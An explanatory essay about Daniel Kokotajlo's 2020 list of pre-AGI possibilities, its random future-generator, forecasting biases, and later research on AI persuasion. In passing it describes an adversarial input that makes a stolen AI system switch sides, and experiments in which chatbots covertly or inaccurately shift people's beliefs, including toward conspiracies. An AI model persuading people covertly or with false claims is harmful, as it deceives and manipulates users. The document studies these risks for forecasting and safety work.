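# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Relevant pre-AGI possibilities" as a method for widening AI forecasting scenarios

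## The 2020 list and the assumption it was meant to correct

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and competently perform the full range of tasks humans do. People who plan for its effects mostly have a powerful form in mind, "advanced AGI", and they put much work into estimating how long it will take somebody to develop it. These estimates, called AI timelines, don't describe how the world will change in the meantime. If advanced AGI is fifteen years away, it will arrive in a world shaped by fifteen more years of history.

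In June 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo tried to fill some of the gap with a list. He was then a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies decision-relevant questions about the future of AI. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes 47 ways the world might change before advanced AGI arrives. Most entries include a short note on why the change could matter to people who work on AI policy or AI safety (preventing AI systems from causing serious harm). Kokotajlo began the list as a research project but published it as a blog post because he had come to see it as a speculative brainstorm. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

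### The default and two remedies

Kokotajlo wrote that people who reason about AGI imagine it by default appearing in a world basically like the present, even though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then.

Few people would defend the assumption that the world will be much the same when AGI arrives. They make it without writing it down, when they plan as if the same countries will lead in AI, voters will care about it as much as they do now, and chips will cost the same. Someone can believe that AGI is twenty years away and still argue about how the current US government would react to it. Someone who made a twenty-year plan in 2000 on the same assumption would have missed smartphones, social media and, in the final year, a pandemic.

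Kokotajlo saw two ways to deal with the problem. A strategist can reason in abstract terms and look for conclusions that hold whatever happens in the meantime, or write down particular changes that might happen and check each piece of reasoning against them. He thought both were valuable, but he mostly used the abstract approach, so he suspected that listing possible changes would bring easy gains.

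An abstract argument about AI should hold in every plausible future, but in practice authors test it only against the futures they happen to think of, and those may all look like 2020 with better computers. A written list of specific possibilities makes it harder to consider only such futures, but it doesn't help with possibilities nobody has listed.

### What is on the list

Kokotajlo collected entries by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the web and reading existing lists. The three lists he named were Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, a list of predictions by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the projects of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. All three focus heavily on technology, so entries such as civil war or a world government presumably came from brainstorming and from the people he asked.

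He then shortened the list with two tests. An entry had to be within the realm of plausibility and strategically relevant, which means likely to change what people working on AI safety or AI policy should do. Kokotajlo's one-line summary on the AI Impacts blog reflects the second test by referring to ways the world could be "relevantly different". He applied both tests by guesswork, spent little time on any one entry and kept entries when in doubt. He warned readers to keep their expectations low because the document was "fundamentally a brainstorm, not a taxonomy".

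The categories came last, after he had the entries, and some of the placements are odd. Global economic collapse sits under "human effectiveness", for instance. Kokotajlo also tagged each entry with what he thought the change might affect:

- **Timelines (TML):** how long it takes to develop advanced AI.
- **Technical AI safety (TAS):** how hard it is, technically, to make advanced AI safe, or what sort of technical research that requires.
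- **Policy (POL):** how easy it is to coordinate the people and institutions that could reduce the risks, and which policies bear on this.
- **Chaos (CHA):** how chaotic the world is.
- **Miscellaneous (MIS):** anything else.

The right-hand columns of the table count how many entries in each category carry each tag.

| Category | Entries | Examples | TML | TAS | POL | CHA | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
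| Inputs to AI | 8 | Manufacturing consolidation; hardware overhang | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical tools | 7 | Prediction tools; AI interpretability tools; credible commitment mechanisms | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | Deterioration of collective epistemology; scientific stagnation | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | Change in investment in AGI development; AI alignment warning shot | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
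| Precursors to AGI | 8 | Brain scanning; weak AGI; automation of human labour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | Major leak of AI research; large war; formation of a world government | 3 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | | 31 | 23 | 40 | 36 | 29 |

(Two entries about attitudes also carry a code, ALN, that Kokotajlo's key leaves undefined. It probably stands for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. If so, the technical safety total should be 25.)

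The entries on inputs to AI are mostly about computing hardware. In a hardware overhang, for example, large quantities of hardware already exist when somebody works out the software for a powerful AI system. The developers can then run the system on many machines at once, and its capabilities and prominence in the world could grow very quickly. Kokotajlo also listed the opposite, a hardware underhang, in which researchers know how to build advanced AGI but the necessary chips do not exist yet. A project in that position could not simply copy its AI onto other machines or quickly build an improved version. Several other entries come in opposed pairs like this, because Kokotajlo was collecting possibilities that a plan might have to cope with, and these could include both opposites.

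Kokotajlo's technical tools were technologies well short of AGI. Interpretability tools would let people see an AI system's thoughts, goals and plans. Credible commitment mechanisms would help people trust promises that governments will not enforce, such as a promise to commit a crime, or cannot enforce, such as a promise to try hard at something. People have little reason to trust such promises today, but lie detectors or narrow AI might make them believable. That would make some agreements easier to reach and some threats more credible, so Kokotajlo thought it could either increase or reduce stability. He also included persuasion tools, which would steer people's beliefs or behaviour more reliably than present methods do.

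Human effectiveness covers how well people and societies think and function. It includes collective epistemology, a society's ability to notice problems, discuss them and reach true conclusions, which Kokotajlo thought propaganda, polarisation and failing institutions might wear down. The category also includes new forms of addiction, drugs that boost mental ability, and global catastrophe. He also lists scientific stagnation, which would probably slow AI research too and leave more time for the wars, collapses and ideological shifts elsewhere on the list to happen before AGI. How much of the list a person needs to worry about therefore depends partly on when they expect AGI.

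The attitudes category is short, but it includes "warning shot", which has become a standard term in AI safety. A warning shot is a convincing real-world failure of AI alignment that occurs before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo expected that such an event could motivate more work on the risks and provide evidence about what they look like.

The precursors include three incomplete forms of AGI. Weak AGI can do everything humans do, but less well than a skilled person. Expensive AGI is smarter than any human, but costs so much that few can use it for some time. Slow AGI matches the smartest humans, but takes far longer to train than the AI systems of 2020 did. Safety researchers could study any of these before cheap, fast, capable AGI arrived. The category also covers biological routes. A detailed brain scan, combined with a good low-level understanding of neurons and enough computing power, might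 allow someone to emulate a particular person's brain.

The largest category is about power, with entries ranging from espionage and surveillance to the sudden destruction of a technology hub. For that last entry, Kokotajlo cited research that estimated a 2% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or more in San Francisco by 2044.

Kokotajlo tagged 40 of the 47 entries for policy, 36 for chaos and 31 for timelines. He guessed that most of these changes would alter who has to agree with whom, and how stable the world is while they try, whereas arguments about the future of AI tend to focus on dates. He tracked chaos because flexible long-term strategies may gain value in a chaotic world relative to strategies that depend on a specific prediction.

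### Checking a plan against one entry

Kokotajlo's version of entry 36, the automation of human labour, is two sentences long. He writes that if automation speeds up substantially before advanced AGI, there could be social upheaval and dramatic economic growth, and this might affect investment in AI. The entry has all five tags.

A hypothetical small policy institute in 2020 expects advanced AGI in about 2040. It plans to spend fifteen years earning the trust of civil servants and the few leading AI companies, and then to get those companies to sign a joint safety standard. The plan depends on conditions that looked stable in 2020. Few voters thought much about AI, officials treated it as a technical subject, and a handful of firms did most of the spending.

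If automation puts large numbers of people out of work, voters will think about AI a great deal, and the institute can no longer assume that the public will stay out of AI policy. The officials it has cultivated may lose their posts, or may find that a finance ministry or a party leader now makes the decisions. AI might become a partisan issue, which would make a quiet agreement between companies and civil servants hard to defend. But an angry public might also demand the limits that the institute wants. The entry leaves open whether the political change would help or hurt the institute.

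Kokotajlo's list describes how automation could raise economic growth and so put more resources into AI research. He cited models by the economist Robin Hanson in which wholesale use of machine intelligence raises growth rates by a factor of ten or more. In his entry on investment, he adds that a rapid increase in funding might bring advanced AGI sooner, possibly with a smaller share going to safety. In that case the institute would not have until 2040, or fifteen years to build trust, and the handful of companies might have become several dozen, some of them state-owned. A backlash could also reduce investment and delay AGI.

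A standard drafted around the AI systems of 2020 might also be technically unsuited to systems that already do much of the world's work, although those systems would give researchers far more to test it on.

The institute only has to notice that its plan fails if automation speeds up, and then ask how hard the plan would be to repair. It doesn't have to believe that automation will speed up. Some repairs are easy, such as drafting the standard in the second year and revising it as systems change, or getting to know politicians in more than one party. If a repair would mean starting again from nothing, the probability of the entry matters too, and the list alone doesn't help estimate it.

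### Will the world really be that different?

One commenter on the post rejected the premise and assumed by default that the world would not be very different from today in strategically relevant ways. The commenter thought it might be, but saw no strong reason to assume so, and still strongly endorsed thinking about big possible changes. Kokotajlo replied that he might have been overconfident in claiming that almost everyone agreed with the premise, that he had generalised from the people he had talked to, and that his bar for strategic relevance was somewhat low.

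The low bar matters more than the show of hands. One entry on the list has computing hardware improving at least as fast as Moore's Law, the historical trend of transistors per chip doubling about every two years, and another has progress falling substantially below that pace. Together they cover nearly every possible future, so something on the list is almost certain to happen. But the commenter was asking how many changes will be large enough to overturn a sensible plan, and a brainstorm contains no evidence about that.

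The objection seems right on this point, but it weakens the method less than it might appear to. A planner who thinks the world will probably stay much the same can still check the plan against 47 entries in an afternoon, though the premise affects how much the planner should expect to find.

A study of cars that fail to start also gives some reason to distrust the feeling that nothing much will change.

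### The fault-tree experiment

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into branches of possible causes. They described it again in a later chapter on how people perceive risk, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers warned the students that the named categories probably did not cover everything. For every 100 trips delayed by a starting failure, the students estimated how many delays each branch caused.

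Ninety-three students saw the full tree and put 7.8% of failures under "other". Two other groups saw trees that lacked three branches. Students who kept the missing branches in mind should have added those branches' share to "other". One group's tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, to which the full-tree students had assigned 39% of failures. That group should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but it put only 14% there.

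The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
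| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches blamed the battery for 43% of failures, against 26% among those with the full tree. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did noticeably better by the measure in the last column, but they still missed more than half of what had been removed, and with groups this small the difference may not mean much.

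The follow-up study most relevant to the commenter's doubt replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures, from all causes together, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If the effect carries over to forecasting, someone with few concrete changes in mind will underrate the likelihood of each missing change and the chance that the world changes much at all. Imagining AGI in a world like the present amounts to working from a tree with almost no branches. The commenter's impression could still be correct, but an impression formed without a list is weaker evidence than it feels like.

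Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this. The first was availability, the tendency to judge a thing likely when examples come easily to mind. The second was ambiguity about which causes belong to which branch, since a person may file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. The third was credibility, the idea that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. Availability was the main cause, and ambiguity contributed. This is encouraging for anyone who makes lists, because writing a possibility down directly addresses the failure to think of it.

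The result may not apply directly to AI forecasting. The "should have been" figures come from other participants' estimates, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that people's answers depend on the diagram, but not which answers are true. Car trouble is also familiar and has a fairly settled set of causes. The decades before AGI are unfamiliar and have no such settled set, which probably makes people forget more possibilities, but these studies did not test that.

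The same evidence also counts against relying on the finished list. Its 47 entries are much more complete than no list, but they still leave possibilities out, and readers may not notice. Slovic and colleagues reported that removing large sections of the diagram had little influence on how complete people judged it to be. Kokotajlo's list also has no "all other" entry, which even the smallest car diagram had. The "Generate Future" button that he and his colleague Asya Bergal built to draw random futures from the list can therefore only return what somebody has already thought of. A user could add an entry for everything else and give it a higher probability than feels natural. In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out that the list omitted progress in algorithms, and Kokotajlo agreed to add it.

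## Drawing random futures from the list

Checking a plan against one entry at a time misses how entries combine. A plan might survive rapid automation or a large war alone but fail if both happen. The 47 entries allow about 140 trillion combinations (2⁴⁷), too many to check, so Kokotajlo and Bergal's "Generate Future" button picks combinations at random.

The user enters a credence next to each entry, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, they assign to that change occurring in a strategically relevant way before advanced AI arrives. Every box starts at 0. When the user clicks the button, the program selects each entry independently, with the probability entered, and shows the selected ones. An entry at 0.3 appears in about three draws out of ten.

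A second button fills the boxes with Kokotajlo's own guesses. He spent a few seconds on each and told readers not to take them seriously, partly because it isn't clear what would count as each entry happening. He included them so that people who didn't have time to make their own estimates could still have fun clicking. The worked examples below use illustrative probabilities, not his.

### How likely is an unchanged world?

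If a user gives every entry a probability of 0.2, a draw contains 47 × 0.2 = 9.4 entries on average. The standard deviation is √(47 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.7, so most draws contain between 7 and 12 entries. A draw with no entries, which represents the present plus AGI, has a probability of 0.8⁴⁷, or about 1 in 36,000. Fewer than 1% of draws contain fewer than four entries.

This seems to refute the habit of imagining AGI in today's world. Someone can think each change on the list is unlikely and still be committed to expecting about nine of them. People who dismiss the entries one by one may never notice this.

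But the figure of 1 in 36,000 is only as good as the guess of 0.2, and it changes enormously with smaller guesses.

| Probability of each entry | Average number of entries | Chance of an empty future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9.4 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 39% |

The commenter who expected a world not very different from today's could consistently hold that view by giving each entry a 2% probability, though 2% would be low for a list with such a loose standard of relevance.

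The calculation also assumes that the entries are independent, so that one happening doesn't change the probability of another. Suppose instead that the coming decades are equally likely to be calm or turbulent, and that each entry has a probability of 0.05 in a calm world and 0.35 in a turbulent one. Each entry still has an overall probability of 0.2, and the average is still 9.4 entries. But the chance of an empty future is now about 1 in 22, because half of all futures are calm and 9% of those are empty, while turbulent futures are almost never empty. The standard deviation also rises, from 2.7 to about 7.5. Futures with about nine changes are rare, so a planner should prepare for either two or three changes or about sixteen.

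### Entries that depend on each other

Kokotajlo called the missing correlations a major limitation of the button and left users to correct for them by hand. Two pairs of entries show how big the errors can be.

Faster hardware progress (entry 2) and hardware stagnation (entry 3) cannot both happen. A user might give each a probability of 0.4 and leave 0.2 for something in between. Persuasion tools and the deterioration of collective epistemology tend to go together, since Kokotajlo thought strong persuasion tools could lead to a breakdown of collective epistemology. The user might give each of these a probability of 0.3, with a 0.2 chance that both happen.

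| Pair | | Both | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware, hardware stagnation | User's belief | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| | Button's draws | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Persuasion tools, worse collective epistemology | User's belief | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| | Button's draws | 9% | 42% | 49% |

About one future in six has hardware both advancing rapidly and stagnating, a contradiction the user will notice. The error in the other pair is harder to spot, because a future with powerful persuasion tools and healthy public debate looks reasonable but comes up twice as often as the user thinks it should.

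Kokotajlo suggested that users redraw any future that seems silly, and that they settle seemingly contradictory entries by flipping a coin or by choosing the one that better fits what else came up. Redrawing and coin-flipping both distort the user's probabilities. If the user throws out every draw that contains both hardware entries, each entry appears in only 29% of the remaining futures, down from 40%. With coin flips, each appears in 32%. A user who wants 40% after the coin flips must enter 0.55 for each.

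That repair works for one pair, but 47 entries make 1,081 pairs, and most of the dependence between entries is weaker and less obvious than a contradiction.

### Five years at a time

Kokotajlo also offered an alternate procedure that he thought mostly avoided the problem:

1. Fill each box with the probability that the entry happens in the next five years.
2. Click the button and treat the result as the history of those five years.
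3. Revise every probability for the following five years in light of that history.
4. Draw again, and keep going until satisfied.

Kokotajlo used a random number generator to decide whether AGI arrived in each year. If the user sets the chance of arrival at 5% a year, AGI arrives within ten years in about 40% of runs, leaving little time for the possibilities on the list to happen. In some other runs, it takes several decades. The default procedure hides this difference because each credence covers every possible arrival date.

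The third step lets the user account for dependence between periods. Suppose persuasion tools have a 0.3 chance of appearing in the first five years, collective epistemology has a 0.3 chance of deteriorating in the next five, and the chance of both is 0.2. If persuasion tools come up in the first draw, the user raises the probability of deterioration to 0.67 (0.2 ÷ 0.3). Otherwise, the user lowers it to 0.14 (0.1 ÷ 0.7).

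The downward revision is easy to forget because nothing has happened to prompt it. A user who only revises upwards will see collective epistemology deteriorate in 41% of runs instead of 30%. If the user makes the same mistake with many entries, the futures will be wilder than the user's beliefs imply.

Within a single period, the button still treats every entry as independent, so hardware can both advance rapidly and stagnate in the same five years. Shorter periods reduce this problem but require more estimates. Covering twenty years takes 188 estimates in five-year steps and 940 in one-year steps.

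### One draw, written out

Kokotajlo used the alternate procedure to generate one detailed trajectory. His first draw, for 2020 to 2025, contained six entries: much better computing hardware, prediction tools, a shift favouring counterespionage, credible commitment mechanisms, deterioration of collective epistemology, and automation of human labour. He then had to write a story in which all six happened.

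In the story, new chip designs make computing far cheaper, and developers use it to train AI forecasting systems. The same technology can recognise normal network traffic, so it catches intruders, and counterespionage gains on espionage. Tesla wins the legal right to run driverless taxis by 2023, and by 2025 about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs. Companies use automated blockchain contracts for deals that a government might not enforce. Most Americans get their news from social media, where it is a mixture of propaganda, clickbait and outrage.

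Next he rolled dice for the year AGI would arrive and got 2029. He revised his probabilities and drew nine entries for 2025 to 2030. Improved hardware, prediction tools and the shift towards counterespionage came up again. The other six were science automation and research tools, AI interpretability tools, manufacturing consolidation, a shift in public attention to AGI, a change in investment in AGI, and new social movements about AI.

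He made automation the cause of most of these. People who lost their jobs form a movement to ban or restrict AI. A study finds that Teslas are slightly more likely to run over black or Hispanic people, politicians demand to know why, and researchers make real progress on interpretability. AI hardware attracts heavy investment, but the fixed costs are so high that only three corporations, in two locations, make most of it.

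Developers create AGI by giving automated research tools a list of criteria and an enormous amount of computing power. Only two companies are seriously competing by then. Counterespionage is so strong that neither learns much about the other's work, and one reaches AGI four months ahead. The story stops in 2030 with the struggle for control of the future unresolved, because Kokotajlo wasn't sure what would happen.

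The four-month lead is probably the most useful part of the story. Manufacturing consolidation and better counterespionage don't sound dramatic, so someone checking a plan against each entry separately might overlook both. Together they make one company the only one with AGI for four months, and a plan that relies on several developers keeping each other in check would fail.

The trajectory is a random sample, not a forecast. If every entry had a 0.13 chance of being drawn in the first period, roughly the share that came up, the probability of drawing exactly those six would be about 1 in 60 million. Comparing the story's details with later events is therefore a poor test of the method. A better test would compare the credences with how many entries occurred, although the vague criteria would make scoring contentious.

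### Reasons for leaving it to chance

Kokotajlo thought this way of producing detailed futures was less biased than the usual method, which in his experience is to start with some important feature, such as an AI takeover, and gradually add details that seem to fit. He often found himself filling in the past of a story to justify its present, "whereas in the real world the future flows from the past".

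A random draw stops an author from choosing only events that suit the theme. Few people writing about an AI takeover would think of including blockchain contracts. But the author still writes everything that connects the events, and can steer it towards a favourite ending. When Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for the second period of his own example, he took into account that AGI would arrive in 2029. The second draw then included three of the list's five entries on attitudes toward AGI, after none in the first. Adjusting the probabilities this way is valid, since the last years before AGI will probably be unusual, but it means working out the past from a known ending, which is the habit he wanted to avoid.

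Kokotajlo's second reason was that the brain may be bad at simulating randomness. He doubted that he could mark his credences on a list and then imagine a future that sampled from them fairly. His only evidence was this self-assessment, but the claim is plausible. With 47 entries at 0.2, a fair draw contains about nine changes on average, with no common theme, and a person making up a future would probably stop at three or four that belong together. The button solves this problem, but it can't improve the credences, and a user who keeps redrawing until the result looks sensible will reintroduce much of the bias.

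The button can also help people check whether their credences are too high overall. Kokotajlo once decided that his probably were, because the futures they produced were "too crazy". This may be a better use for the button than writing stories. People who make 47 separate estimates rarely add them up, and a draw shows them roughly how many of the possibilities they are predicting in total.

The average number of entries in a draw equals the sum of the credences, whether or not the entries are correlated. So if the futures seem crazy because too much happens in them, the user's credences conflict with their general sense of how fast the world changes. If the futures seem crazy because the entries clash with one another, the cause may be the missing correlations, in which case lowering the credences would be the wrong fix.

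Even when the total is the problem, the user has to decide whether to distrust the credences or the feeling of craziness. Kokotajlo distrusted the credences. But the feeling that the future can't be that strange might just be the old default assumption that it will resemble the present, and the fault-tree experiment is a reason to distrust that feeling. One way to decide would be to count how many changes of similar size took place in a past period, such as 2000 to 2020.

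### Ruling out combinations

Futures researchers have another way to deal with contradictory combinations, called general morphological analysis. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used it in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* to build scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now, as a guide to the signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets.

The researchers began with three factors. The economy could have scarcity or not, political power could belong to one, few, all or none, and society could be hierarchical or distributed. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, built from 20 different pairs of conditions. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected the eight pairs that scored below 2. Rule by one person, for example, was incompatible with a distributed society. They then removed every combination that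 contained a rejected pair, which left only three of the 16.

They then did the same for five factors that describe technology, such as how it is spread through space and whether anyone plans its development. This time they kept only pairs with the top score, which ruled out 50 of 113 pairs and left 11 of the 360 combinations. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. This saved the researchers a lot of time, but they had to correct some of its assessments.

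The two rounds rejected similar shares of the pairs, 40% and 44%, but the first removed 81% of the combinations and the second 97%. Every pair in a combination has to pass, and three conditions form only three pairs, while five form ten. A future that settles all 47 of Kokotajlo's entries contains 1,081 pairs. If the standard were at all strict, very few futures would survive, and those would probably each fit a single theme, which real history often doesn't. Haqq-Misra and colleagues' first round eliminated every combination with "rule by none".

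This method works better than the button for the two hardware entries, because nobody has to redraw or flip coins. It helps much less with persuasion tools and collective epistemology. Those two entries are consistent, so they pass, but a consistency score isn't a probability and can't show that they should appear together in 20% of futures rather than 9%.

Morphological analysis also produces end states without the events that lead to them. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that searches for sequences of events. An analyst specifies the present situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires, and which conditions can't hold at the same time. The analyst also chooses the outcomes that distinguish one scenario from another and a limit on the number of events. The program then finds every combination of outcomes reachable within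 that limit and returns one story for each. It doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage.

The researchers tried this on relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program reached eight of them. Five pairs were at war in at least one scenario, and three of those had actually fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario had gone to war by then.

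Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three wars only about one time in 45. But the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. They counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. Iran was also already hostile to Israel and the United States in the starting data, so two of the three wars were not hard to think of. The program sometimes reached the right outcome through strange events. In its Russia–Ukraine scenario, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia before the invasion.

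A search like this one is better for finding out whether any reachable future would make a plan fail, because it produces stories for unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones. Estimating how often the plan would fail requires probabilities, and therefore something like Kokotajlo's button with its handling of correlations fixed.

Like the button, the program is limited to what somebody has thought to include. Abdelwahed and colleagues also modelled disruptions to shipping, including at the Panama Canal. In January 2024, when drought had reduced traffic through the canal, the shipping company Maersk began moving some cargo across Panama by train. The program's scenarios could not include this because the model had no railway.

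## From the list to persuasion tools and year-by-year scenarios

In November 2020, five months after publishing the list, Kokotajlo returned to the subject of its tenth entry. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is a speculative essay about how technology for steering people's beliefs might improve before AGI, and how that would affect public debate. By then he was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies risks from advanced AI. The essay never mentions the list, so the documented connection between them is their shared author and subject.

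Kokotajlo described six kinds of tool:

- Analyzers test and target messages, as political campaigns already do with focus groups and demographic data, but for many more kinds of content.
- Feeders choose what people see. Recommendation algorithms and search engines are existing examples.
- Chatbots talk to people directly. A company might train one to keep users engaged and later retrain it to persuade them.
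- Coaches suggest what a human persuader should say next, based on the conversation so far.
- Drugs make people more suggestible, perhaps in combination with a coach or a chatbot.
- An "Imperius Curse", after a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books, is an input that makes its target agree to a request or even switch sides. Kokotajlo presumed it would work only on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy of the system and experiment until something worked.

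He gave several reasons these tools might outpace people's defences before AGI arrives. Persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, and most of the tools already existed in weak forms. They depend on data and language models, which were improving quickly. Better language models would make it cheap to measure something as subtle as a person's ideology, and developers can train a system to change whatever they can measure. A system could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people, refining tactics that no human has the time or data to perfect. Some developers might hold back because the work seemed unethical or risky, but he thought that as costs fell, somebody would eventually go ahead and others would follow.

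The tools wouldn't have to be very powerful. Kokotajlo thought an analyzer that gave a group's ideas a 10% higher replication rate would be a big deal. If that advantage compounds over 25 rounds of spreading, the ideas end up with about eleven times as many adherents as they would have had otherwise (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8).

Kokotajlo expected ideological groups to use the tools on outsiders, and on their own members to make them harder to win over. Large groups have more money and data, and the tools improve with use, so the likely result is fewer, more powerful ideologies. People who suspect that any argument might be a trap may also stop listening to arguments and judge speakers by which side they are on. A society like that is worse at noticing and solving problems, including those of AI safety. Kokotajlo argued that this effectively shortens AI timelines, because the date that matters is when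 it becomes too late to reduce the risk, and that date may come well before any AI system takes over.

He expected the tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and collective epistemology to get worse, but not massively. He thought there was a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment.

### Persuasion in experiments

Researchers have since tested one of the six tools, the chatbot, in detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

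| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were skilled and well prepared. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

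The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Among both humans and AI systems, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

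Kokotajlo imagined software refining persuasion tactics for particular kinds of people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an earlier study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which tailoring messages to a person's attitudes and demographics did little to make them more persuasive, while including many facts helped. In the same study, extra training aimed at persuasion helped more than making the model bigger, which gives Kokotajlo some support. He also expected such tools to learn constantly from the entire population, which these experiments didn't test.

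In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than a control group, while those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21p more. The AI system's advantage therefore extends beyond survey answers to actual donations.

The effects on attitudes mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

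Kokotajlo also considered the hopeful possibility that the side that is right might win more often if every side in a debate has powerful tools for making arguments. He thought this unlikely. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage.

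But telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections could reverse the damage. Kokotajlo had suggested that people might make truth win in some domains "by setting the rules of the debate". An accuracy requirement is such a rule, but it only helps if whoever runs the model wants to follow it.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

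The 2020 list has separate entries for persuasion tools and for the deterioration of collective epistemology, and the evidence for the second is much weaker. An AI system that wins arguments in paid experiments may have little effect on society if few people argue with it outside them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation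 moved it by 21.

Part of the gap probably reflects exposure, since the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. Real chatbots can't force anyone into a debate either, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. A one-point shift could still matter, because among 100 million users it would be equivalent to a million people changing their answer, unless rival chatbots pushed the other way.

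Campaigns had trouble getting voters to talk to AI. Some campaigns in the US midterm elections experimented with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, targeted voters would have moved by only about 0.2 points out of 100 on average.

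Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

None of these researchers tested analyzers or feeders, and Kokotajlo suspected that the best persuasion tools might never be chatbots. A company that runs a news feed already has its users' attention, which the campaigns lacked. So the evidence against large effects on society is fairly good for chatbots that argue, but we can't conclude much from it about algorithms that choose what people read.

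### Writing futures by hand

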